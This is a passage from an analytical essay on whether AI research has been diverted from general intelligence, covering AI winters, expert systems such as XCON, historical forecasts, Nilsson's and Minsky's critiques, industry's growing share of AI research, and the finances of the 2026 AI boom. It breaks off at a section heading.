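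The dates don't fit well with the usual story that the book killed the field. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had given up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and a group around Bernard Widrow, a leading engineer in the field, had also stopped by 1969. Marvin Denicoff, another Navy official, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to get larger grants well before the book appeared. The Navy could offer him perhaps $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) gave hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars to other AI groups, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols according to rules. Denicoff thought ARPA had turned Rosenblatt down because he offered no large practical payoff.

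Minsky and Papert wrote the book partly because they thought research on neural networks was a waste of money and effort. They were making the diversion claim about the line of work that eventually produced language models, whose networks have many layers. This is a good reason to be careful with such claims when they rest on what a method can do today. It doesn't mean that funders should have given Rosenblatt large sums. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the 1960s.

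### Military money in the 1970s

Growth in US government spending on science slowed from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the defence budget for 1970 then required military research to be directly relevant to a military need. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell said the amendment had left Rosenblatt with very little funding by his death in 1971. The rule applied to work without an obvious use, whether or not it was going well.

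Speech research lost funding even though it had an obvious use. From 1970 to 1975, ARPA paid several centres to develop programs that understood continuous speech. In a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), an audience member recalled that people had seen the effort as a failure and that severe cuts had followed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, who hadn't been there at the time, blamed politics, based on what colleagues had told him. He said officials had sacrificed the speech programme to pay for new things. Most of the agency's other AI work survived.

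Historians disagree on whether the 1970s were a winter for the field as a whole. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, found that some histories start the first AI winter around 1973. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He wrote that basic research had trouble, but the promise of applications kept total funding up.

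The two accounts can both be right if money moved from general work to applied work. That is fairly good evidence for the first premise of the complaint. But Nilsson also wrote that AI turned from general problem-solving systems to expert programs during the 1970s partly because building general systems was "very hard". To some extent, then, researchers left general work because they were stuck, which counts against the third premise, that direct work would have achieved more.

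### How an expert system works

The expert programs Nilsson meant became the main product of the next boom. An expert system combines a set of if-then rules with an inference engine. Its builders usually collect the rules by questioning specialists. The inference engine is a program that repeatedly finds a rule that fits the facts of a case, applies it and adds the result to the facts.

Here is a made-up example with two rules for checking computer orders:

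1. If the order includes a disk drive and no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot, add a cabinet and put the controller in it.

A customer orders a computer and a disk drive, and the computer already fills its only cabinet. Rule 1 fits, so the program adds a controller. The new controller has no slot, so rule 2 now fits, and the program adds a cabinet. Neither rule fits any more, so the program stops. It has determined that this order needs a second cabinet, although no rule links disk drives to cabinets.

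If the manufacturer brings out a drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 will add an unnecessary part, and rule 2 may add a cabinet to hold it. The program can't detect the mistake because it contains no information about what a controller is for. Someone who understands both the hardware and the rules has to correct rule 1, then check that the correction doesn't break any other rule.

### XCON's savings and its upkeep

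XCON, originally called R1, checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) VAX computers. A VAX typically had about 90 components, and XCON added any that were missing from the order and worked out where each one went. John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it after DEC's own attempts with conventional programs had failed.

The program paid off, but estimates of its savings vary. Muehlhauser quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which puts the savings at $40 million a year by 1986. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* gives $25 million, and reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy. It is unclear whether either savings figure subtracts maintenance costs.

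That cost was considerable, as Stephen Polit described from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond*. XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980 and had grown to 2,500 within a few years. DEC's engineers took about a year to learn to maintain it, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. When DEC added a second program, to help its sales staff, the people maintaining XCON had no time for it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

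By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of them changed every year. It found XCON's performance satisfactory, but the program was becoming harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new language. XCON did the narrow job it was built for, but its rules had to keep changing because DEC kept bringing out new products and the program could not learn about them by itself.

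### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Other companies wanted the same savings. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and that nearly every major American corporation had an AI group. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

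Many of these groups bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Later in the decade, cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The collapse was a disaster for the manufacturers, but it is weak evidence against expert systems, since a company could move the same software to a cheaper computer.

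Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project in October 1981. Olazaran describes it as a ten-year, $850 million programme with an emphasis on ordinary language and knowledge-based programs. The American and British governments, worried about falling behind, soon announced large computing programmes too. The Japanese engineers built parallel computers for logical inference, but the project ended in 1992 with few commercial uses and nothing like a machine that could reason and converse on ordinary subjects. Of the big promises made in the 1980s, this was the closest to a promise of general AI. Its failure is stronger evidence against pursuing general AI through special hardware and logic than against the goal itself.

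### The warning in 1984

The 1984 panel took place at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, near the height of the boom. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) chaired it. He asked the audience to imagine a worst case five years on, in which the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles and the Fifth Generation had failed, every start-up had collapsed, nobody could get money for AI, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it or even a milder version was likely.

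Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He expected large companies to set up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, lose patience when the groups produced little, and complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. The more he learned about why AI's research problems were hard, the fewer people he saw working on them, and he feared that newcomers would think a doctorate "means building another expert system". Yet he had started companies himself, and he thought AI had promised so much that some of its researchers now had to deliver working products.

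John McDermott, on the same panel, thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. When asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, he listed several, but he could not say how widely owners outside DEC used theirs or how much money the systems saved them. This was weak evidence for an industry that would soon be worth billions. A businessman from a very large company told the panel that his group was already avoiding the term "AI".

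The pessimists predicted more accurately than the optimists, although Drew McDermott's worst case only partly came true. Many of the start-ups and the Lisp machine companies failed, and DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s. Ohlander correctly predicted a shake-out among the machine makers and expert system companies, but he expected government funding to hold steady or rise. The Japanese government did not pull out early. *AI winter* (2021), a popular account of the period, credits the warning to Schank and Minsky and dates the start of the industry's collapse to three years later. The printed transcript does not list Minsky among the speakers.

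### How widespread was the early overconfidence?

Schank admitted to the 1984 audience that he had promised too much ten years earlier. AI researchers have a reputation for overpromising, and Muehlhauser checked the original sources to see whether they deserve it. He concluded that hype was greatest between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how much there was.

The most notorious forecast appeared in 1970 in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, when according to one historian the robot could barely get along a straight corridor. But Charles Rosen, who worked on the robot, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but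 had brought the group a good deal of notoriety, and Olazaran thinks it helped them get funding.

Muehlhauser is also cautious about a 1960 forecast by Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, so he may not have meant general AI. This defence is only partly convincing, because a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is larger in other jobs. Simon's claim about what machines could do was still very strong, even though his economic forecast was moderate.

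Some researchers really were overconfident. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to transform science would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

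A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Muehlhauser adds that most early papers on AI made no forecast, and suggests that optimists may have had more reason to publish their guesses.

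Some leading figures were also cautious in public. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, although they run on conventional digital chips.

Muehlhauser judges that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mostly about narrow expert systems. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from trends in computer power. The collection is small, and he warns that it may be heavily biased, but it agrees with the histories he read, which report that most researchers had learned by the mid-1970s how hard general AI would be. The largest AI boom of the twentieth century therefore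 came after most of the field had stopped promising general intelligence.

### Three explanations of the winters

Failed promises of general intelligence explain some of AI's disappointments. The perceptron's publicity is the clearest example, but the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s also fit, as does the Fifth Generation to a lesser extent. Lighthill counted such failures against general research. But even the perceptron did not lose its funding simply because it failed to walk and talk as promised, since Rosenblatt's sponsors mainly wanted to know what practical use it would have.

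More of the money went to narrow products that did not scale. Machine translation worked on chosen sentences but failed on real articles. Expert systems worked well when the task had clear limits and the owner could pay for constant upkeep, but many companies that bought them had neither. These two cycles are strong evidence against the view that the field would have avoided its winters by keeping to modest commercial goals. They also give some support to critics of applied work, because the barrier Yngve described in machine translation was a lack of general understanding.

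The third explanation is unsteady funding, and the 1970s are the best example. The Mansfield Amendment changed what counted as a good project regardless of which research was succeeding, and Ohlander gives a similar account of the speech programme. Unsteady funding also partly explains Rosenblatt's later years. Yovits recalled that Rosenblatt's involvement in a peace movement kept him from getting a security clearance, although the Navy worked with him anyway.

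In practice the causes overlap, because a disappointment gives funders a reason to act on a change of priorities. When a narrow product fails, funders may also cut general research that shares its name, so an application can harm general AI without taking any researchers away from it. Neither the diversion claim nor the dead-end claim describes this risk. Brooks tried to prevent such cuts with his 1966 letter, and Schank feared them in 1984.

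### The boom of 2026

The companies now building the most general AI systems are also selling them, on a far larger scale than AI was sold in the 1980s. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The company had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

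OpenAI earned $10 billion in revenue in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). On that measure, it spent a little over two dollars for every dollar it earned. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

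These figures support the case for another disappointment, because commitments on this scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly for years. Anthropic's growth from one quarter to the next fell from about 144% to about 47%. That is still extremely fast, but the outcome depends heavily on whether growth keeps slowing. Competition could also hold prices down. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. If customers will accept a slightly older model, the leading companies may struggle to earn back what they spend.

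None of this would mean the technology had failed. Investors can lose money on something that works if they pay too much for it or if competitors drive down the price. Workstations that ran Lisp well ruined the Lisp machine companies. A fall in AI shares would not make GPT-6 Astra worse at mathematics, and people who had downloaded a model could keep using it.

ALPAC's comparison of costs is a better test of the technology. In the 1960s, correcting a machine translation took longer and cost more than having a person translate the text from scratch. If companies found the same when checking language models' work, the models would have failed at that task, however much investors liked them. Growing sales are some evidence that many customers are not finding this, though customers in the 1980s also spent billions on AI before changing their minds.

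A sharp fall in investment would still slow research, probably more than it did in earlier cycles. In 1966 Pierce thought $3 million a year would support basic work at four or five centres. The leading companies now need billions of dollars' worth of computing to train and run their most general models, and much of that money comes from investors who expect the products to sell.

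## Whether applications draw work away from general problems

In the 1990s and 2000s, long before companies spent billions of dollars on general models, several senior researchers complained that AI research had turned to producing specialised programs. Their complaint amounts to the first premise, that most of the effort goes into something other than general AI, and they based it mostly on what they saw around them. Since about 2020, other researchers have counted papers, people and models, which allows a rough check of that premise. Brain simulation barely affects the counts because so few people work on it.

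### Nilsson and the employment test

Nils Nilsson made the mildest version of the complaint in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). He wrote that early researchers wanted programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people, but that the field had shifted to "performance programs", which are competent in only one area of expertise. XCON, which checked DEC's computer orders, is a typical example. Nilsson thought the field was about to return to general programs, and he expected these to use performance programs as tools, much as people do.

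In his later history of the field, Nilsson (2010) called such systems "habile". A habile system would learn to use a tax program or a route planner, as an accountant learns to use a spreadsheet, and would not need to contain one. He had wanted more effort on general systems in addition to the work on tools, so his claim about diversion was about the balance of effort between the two. He did not think the tools were a dead end, since his general system would need them.

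The turn Nilsson expected was late. In his slides for a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed fields using AI's methods, from genomics to aeronautics, then noted that little work was being done toward human-level AI and asked why. Another slide, credited to his old collaborator Peter Hart, depicts AI's progress as the imitation of younger and younger people, from a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver by 2005 and then a ten-year-old child at a date marked with question marks.

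Nilsson's best-known contribution to this argument is the employment test, which he proposed in 2005. He meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The employment test measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his sample of job titles, which includes roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. The full list had more than 1,500 titles, so machines that could do 300 of those jobs would be about a fifth of the way to passing the test.

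The test on its own doesn't measure generality, because a collection of 1,500 narrow programs, one for each job, would score 100%. Such a collection would be another Kludge AI. Nilsson addressed this by arguing, in a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, that researchers should build "educable" systems rather than special-purpose ones. Educable systems start with a modest set of built-in abilities and can then be taught any of thousands of jobs.

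The practical argument for teaching a system new tasks is that rebuilding it for each one takes a lot of work. Adams and colleagues give the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move it into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to giving a person brain surgery every time they change tasks. DEC had the same trouble with XCON each time it brought out a new product.

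In 1996, Nilsson set a concrete version of the problem. A robot must work in an ordinary office building that has not been adapted for robots, so engineers cannot simplify the surroundings as they had for automatic landing. It must do any errand that a person could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, learn new errands from instruction, and last a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson did not think its builders could anticipate every task, so it would have to plan and learn.

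Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the employment test was far too difficult, and asked them what else they thought human-level AI meant. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, raised a more serious objection, that human-level AI is the wrong goal. According to Nilsson, they pointed out that programs already outperform people in many areas and that there is no shortage of humans. If they are right, work on specialised tools has not drawn the field away from a goal it should have pursued. Nilsson answered that people would keep trying to automate the remaining skills because employers would like to replace expensive workers and scientists want to understand the brain.

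### Minsky's attack in 2003

In a speech in the spring of 2003, Marvin Minsky told AI researchers that their field had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". According to Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003), he dismissed nearly everything the field had done in years, and the researchers he seemed to be criticizing said they were a little insulted.

He meant that AI had stopped attempting the hard problems, above all general human-level intelligence. His main example was common-sense reasoning, where he saw only one large project, Cyc. Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) adds that he particularly disliked the amount of work on autonomous robots.

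Minsky had already misjudged one line of research, neural networks, as a diversion, although nobody could have known in 2003 how wrong he was.

Davies (2005), in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*, agreed with Minsky's criticism even though he was an AI researcher who counted Minsky as a hero and felt insulted by it. He had been growing dissatisfied with the field for the same reason, and he called the attempt to build a human-level mind "the Great Work" to distinguish it from what most of his colleagues did. His account is useful evidence for the first premise because he had nothing to gain by criticizing his own field, though it is still another impression rather than a count.

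Techdirt answered that anyone unhappy with other people's research should do the work themselves. That is unfair to Minsky, who had been trying to explain human thought since the 1950s and wrote two books about it. The reply would be reasonable for a critic who only complained.

The charge about robots is harder to settle, because researchers built them for different purposes. Ever since Shakey, the Stanford robot, some researchers have used robots to make vision, planning and movement work together in one system. Nilsson counts that as work with a general aim, and one such project was trying to build his office errand-runner. But he classes BigDog, a four-legged machine that could carry 340 pounds and keep its footing on an icy car park, as a specialised system. A human operator did most of the steering. Minsky's complaint fits the errand-runner badly but fits BigDog quite well, since improving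 a robot's balance does nothing to give it common sense.

Minsky was right that few people were working on common sense, but he was wrong to infer that the field was standing still. During the years he called brain-dead, machine learning and computer vision were making steady progress on particular tasks, and researchers were developing some of the methods behind today's general systems through such narrow work. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, note that many of the techniques of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, were developed in applied areas such as vision and language.

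### When solved problems stop counting as AI

Defenders of the field have long complained that people stop calling a problem AI once a machine has solved it. Mind Hacks gives the example of chess. In the 1960s, sceptics said a computer would never beat people at chess because the game required intelligence. When computers began to win regularly in the 1980s, the sceptics decided that chess did not require intelligence.

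This habit hides some of the general work that succeeded. The theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, which even the sceptical Roger Needham accepted as a general principle, came with a search method called A*. Navigation programs probably use something very similar to find the shortest route, though Google would tell Nilsson only that it used "state-of-the-art hierarchical graph algorithms". Few drivers would call the result artificial intelligence. Critics who see no general results from AI in use miss them partly because the useful ones now go by other names.

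The habit also distorts counts of applied work, but in the opposite direction. Nilsson observed that research on specialised tools was becoming "less AI-centric" as it merged with statistics, control engineering, image processing and linguistics. A count of only those still called AI researchers will therefore miss some who left to do applied work under another name.

But the sceptics had good reason to change their minds about chess. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine able to beat the world champion would need many other abilities too, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. The complaint about moving goalposts is therefore a good answer to someone who says AI has achieved nothing, but it is a poor answer to Minsky, because he was asking about common sense, which nobody had solved by 2003.

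### Why researchers might avoid the general problem

Critics argue that pressures on almost everyone lead researchers to work on other problems even when they agree that general intelligence matters. There is a counterargument for each pressure they cite.

Minsky blamed short grants for drawing researchers away from general problems. In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *What I think is wrong with modern research*, he recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s the US National Institutes of Health funded promising young scientists for five years and occasionally for ten, whereas by 2011 people had to write a new proposal every year. He and McCarthy had spent the summer of 1952 at Bell Labs, where the staff told them to work on something that might take 40 years and to leave alone anything they could do sooner. Researchers who have to report results within a year will naturally choose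 problems that produce some in that time, and teaching a machine what every child knows takes longer.

This is plausible, but it rests on one man's memory, and the health institutes were not the main source of money for AI. The years of long grants did not produce general AI. Bell Labs also complicates the argument, because it belonged to a telephone company, and a business can plan very far ahead if its income is secure.

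Researchers also need to publish, which is easier in a small specialty with an agreed way of measuring improvement. In Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Minsky said his colleagues suffered from "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to simple formulae. He said they kept defining smaller subspecialties and studying them in more detail, but weren't open to doing things differently.

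The reply is that agreed measurements are useful, and that people working directly on general AI suffered from not having them. Adams and colleagues, who were among the main critics of narrow AI, wrote that, technical difficulties aside, the greatest impediment to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results. They said there were nearly as many designs for a general system as there were researchers. If they were right, more people and money would have helped less than the diversion claim suggests, because the newcomers would have added more designs that nobody could compare.

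Researchers also face pressure to narrow a problem until they can finish it. Terry Winograd's blocks program and the 1954 translation demonstration, which both looked like the beginning of something general, left out most of what makes ordinary language difficult. Success in such a demonstration may therefore show very little about how to make further progress.

Yet most sciences also make progress by working on small problems, as McCarthy argued with his comparison to fruit flies. Minsky wrote in 1961 that a learning system could not handle very hard problems without first getting "a reasonably graded sequence of problems of growing difficulty". His own advice therefore allows for starting small. Whether this leads to progress depends on whether researchers go on to problems that are harder in the way that matters.

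Finally, a product can often satisfy customers without being intelligent. Nilsson wrote that when he logged on to Amazon in about 2009, the site recommended *Lipstick Jungle*, a television drama with Brooke Shields, because he had once downloaded a BBC production of *Othello*. The program looked for customers whose past choices resembled his and suggested what else they had bought, which required no knowledge of Shakespeare or Brooke Shields. This worked well enough to sell things, so Amazon had little reason to pay for a program that understood plays. Nilsson noted that video games are similar, because a character often needs only to look intelligent.

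The strength of this argument depends on the product. People who buy products for translation, office work or programming want something close to general ability, and they will pay for it if anyone can supply it.

Competition between firms can strengthen these pressures. Klinger and colleagues review several economic models of research, including one by Bryan and Lemus in which each discovery makes others possible. Suppose one line of research is worth 10 to the firm that finishes it first and leads to no further discoveries. Another is worth only 3 but makes possible a second discovery worth 20. Society would do better with the second line, which is worth 23 in all. But a firm that expects a rival to make the follow-up discovery compares only 10 with 3, so all the firms race to finish the first line.

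In the same model, a firm that can expect to make both discoveries will instead choose the line worth 23. Klinger and colleagues also point out that companies have a strong incentive to use an investment in as many markets as possible, and they therefore expect companies to concentrate on a few techniques. The same incentive is equally a reason for a company to want a general model, a single system that serves every market.

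### Where the researchers and the computing went

The best-known figures on industry's role come from an article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, published in *Science* in March 2023. In the summary by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's digital economy group, MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, companies increasingly dominate the three things that modern AI research needs, which are computing power, large datasets and skilled people. The article's main comparisons are these:

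| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from industry | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Companies' share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, had the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

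The gap in money was even wider. Companies around the world spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. Ahmed and his co-authors estimated computing power from the number of adjustable weights in a model, and in 2021 the average industrial image-recognition model had 29 times as many weights as the average academic one. Companies were hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006.

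A later article by the same group, Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, describes this as a few firms ending a decades-old division of labour, in which universities did one kind of AI research and companies another. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) likewise found that industry was responsible for almost all the training runs that used the most computing.

These numbers show that people and money moved to companies on a huge scale. They don't prove the first premise, which is about what researchers work on, not who employs them. A new graduate counts as going into industry whether they join a bank to detect fraud or Google's DeepMind to work on general learning. The $340 billion is not broken down by type of work either.

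The figure for large models supports the opposite conclusion. The largest models of 2021 included language models that could attempt almost any task described in words. Companies built almost all of the largest models, so by then most work on the most general systems was commercial. This partly reversed the division the critics had in mind, in which universities worked on general problems and businesses worked on narrow products.

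This put university researchers at a disadvantage. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the study showed academics were being priced out of the subject. Ahmed, quoted in beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, said many researchers he had interviewed had given up certain lines of work because they lacked the computing and engineers to compete. He gave language models as an example of what universities could not build. The companies that pushed these researchers away from the most general systems were therefore working on those systems themselves, rather than selling narrow ones.

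### Whether research has become narrower

A field can employ more people and still explore fewer ideas, and Klinger and colleagues tried to measure this directly. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted on a large preprint site up to August 2020. To find the AI papers, they started with about 89,000 in four core categories, identified the terms typical of them, and added papers from other subjects that used those terms unusually often. They then used a program to group words that tend to appear in the same abstracts into 750 topics, and discarded 193 of these as too common or too vague.

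They measured the field's diversity in three ways. The simplest is how evenly papers are spread over the topics. The second, Rao-Stirling diversity, also depends on how different the topics are. It multiplies two topics' shares of the papers by the distance between them and adds up the results for all pairs. Topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. For example, a field might have two topics with half the papers each. If they are closely related, with a distance of 0.2, the pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the distance is 0.8, it contributes 0.2, and the field is four times as diverse although the papers are spread just as evenly. The third measure adds up the distances regardless of how many papers each topic has, so a few eccentric papers can raise it.

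On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off in about 2017. The third also levelled off, but at a different time. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of choosing papers and finding topics, they usually got the same pattern, and sometimes a decline at the end. "Stagnation" describes this better than "narrowing", because the field was still much more varied in 2020 than in 2012. But 60% of its papers dated from after 2018, and they had not made it any more varied.

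A larger set of papers will cover more topics, so Klinger and colleagues compared samples of equal size. They drew 1,000 random papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, all posted after 2015, and did this 30 times for each comparison. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure.

The result was weaker when they compared organisations. They took 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each and estimated the effect of being a company, after allowing for the number of papers and the year. Companies came out less diverse in 15 of 18 versions, but in only five was the estimate more than twice its margin of uncertainty, the usual minimum for ruling out chance. The published table marks all 18 as at least weakly significant, which can't be right, because one estimate is only 0.15 times its uncertainty. The thematically narrowest organisations included Google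 and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Some of the narrowness may therefore come with being at the centre of the field, whether or not the organisation is a company.

Later writers have sometimes stated the finding more strongly than the data support. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites Klinger and colleagues as showing that AI research, especially in industry, increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods. Their comparison of samples supports the claim that industry research was more concentrated in one period. It does not show that companies' research was getting narrower, and research by the organisations in the study became, if anything, slightly more diverse over time.

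The topics are more informative for the debate about general AI. Companies published more than their share on recommending products, advertising and making programs run fast on graphics chips, as the critics would predict, but also on language and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. University researchers published more than their share on medical scans, clinical records, self-driving vehicles and the legal and ethical side of AI. Several of these are clearly narrow applications, and they are very worthwhile.

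Diversity of research is different from generality, and a field could have more of one and less of the other. If every AI researcher worked on a single program that could learn anything, diversity would be close to zero, but the work would satisfy critics of narrow AI. Companies' concentration on language made their research less diverse, but it led to much more general systems than the more varied academic work did.

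Diversity does protect against a bad bet. Klinger and colleagues compare AI with the car industry, which settled on the combustion engine and found it hard to change when the drawbacks became clear. They found that the symbolic methods McCarthy favoured had lost ground, as had statistical methods outside deep learning. If language models reach a limit that only some neglected idea can overcome, the concentration of research in 2020 will look like a mistake. The history of neural networks is a good reason to take this possibility seriously. Klinger and colleagues open with backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train several layers of weights. It was interesting mathematics for decades before computers were fast enough for it to accomplish much.

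Some critics have called language models themselves the diversion. Klinger and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and others argued that the industry's focus on ever larger models drew effort away from research needing fewer resources. Google opposed publication, and the dispute ended with the company dismissing two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The incident shows that a company can put pressure on research that reflects badly on its main technology. But Bender and her co-authors were not mainly trying to protect work on general AI, so their complaint gives little support to Nilsson's or Minsky's.

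### What citations add

More recent studies have looked at how other researchers use industry's work. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, along with their roughly 1.8 million references and the 2.3 million citations to them. Industry-funded papers had become more common. Compared with unfunded papers, they received more citations, were more insular, and cited recent work more often.

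The last two findings are consistent with researchers building on recent results from similar groups and overlooking older work. They would also be expected in a fast-moving field where most of the relevant work is new. Citation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the data end in 2022, before the commercial boom in language models.

Other evidence suggests that companies have done more than make small improvements. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including a 2024 analysis of several hundred thousand conference papers and 173 notable AI models. The 2024 analysis found that industry teams were more likely to write highly cited and disruptive papers, and produced more models with record results. A paper is usually scored as more disruptive when later researchers cite it without citing the older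 work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. Companies also hire many of the best people and give them more computing power, so the result may partly reflect their staff and resources. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that working for a company turns researchers into mere product developers.

None of these studies classifies research by how general the resulting system is, which would be necessary to test the first premise. The best evidence for the period from the late 1970s to about 2010 is still the testimony of people such as Nilsson, Minsky and Davies, who all thought that general work was scarce, though they disagreed about much else. They were probably right. The premise is much weaker for the 2020s, at least for the largest projects, because the richest companies were spending heavily on general models.

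### Whether sales pay for general AI

Defenders of applied work can also argue that applications made the general models possible. The graphics chips on which researchers first trained large neural networks were designed for video games, and no research budget of the time could have paid for the industry that produced them. Klinger and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which deep learning, once it worked on the available chips, attracted investment that paid for more data and better machines.

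OpenAI also came to depend on commercial money. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a company with a cap on investors' profits, saying it needed to rapidly increase its spending on computing and talent. By then DeepMind, which also set out to build general AI, was costing Google's parent company $1.5 billion a year. Few governments or charities would have covered such costs for long.

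Nilsson foresaw part of this. He thought the prospect of replacing expensive workers would create an "irresistible urge" to automate whatever people are paid to do. He argued that commerce would lead toward general AI in the long run, even if companies spent many years building tools first. AI has also come much closer to his idea of a general program that uses specialised ones as tools, since GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary computer software fairly well.

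The boundary between basic and applied research also matters less than it used to because new research can reach products quickly. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and companies were using it almost at once. Ahmed and his co-authors cite it as an example of work that advanced both science and products. They also warn that a firm that dominates the applications then has a large say in which basic questions researchers ask.

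The best remaining version of the diversion claim is that companies do pursue general intelligence, but only by the route that already sells, and that other routes get neither computing power nor people. The researchers' reports to Ahmed that they had dropped lines of work are some evidence for this, though what they dropped was partly the industry's own approach. A strong case would need evidence of a neglected method that performs well once it is funded.

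Whether applications draw work away from general problems depends a good deal on how long companies can wait for results. Bell Labs could encourage two young visitors to think 40 years ahead because its parent company had a near-monopoly and people were going to keep paying their telephone bills. OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money and have rivals only months behind, so they have much more reason to fund research that will improve their next models than an idea that might take until the 2060s.

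## Whether success at single tasks adds up to general ability

If companies mostly fund research that will improve their next product, progress toward general AI depends largely on whether better products bring it closer. The second premise of the complaint is that they do not, and that a better chess program or fraud detector leaves general intelligence about as far away as before.

### The first-step fallacy

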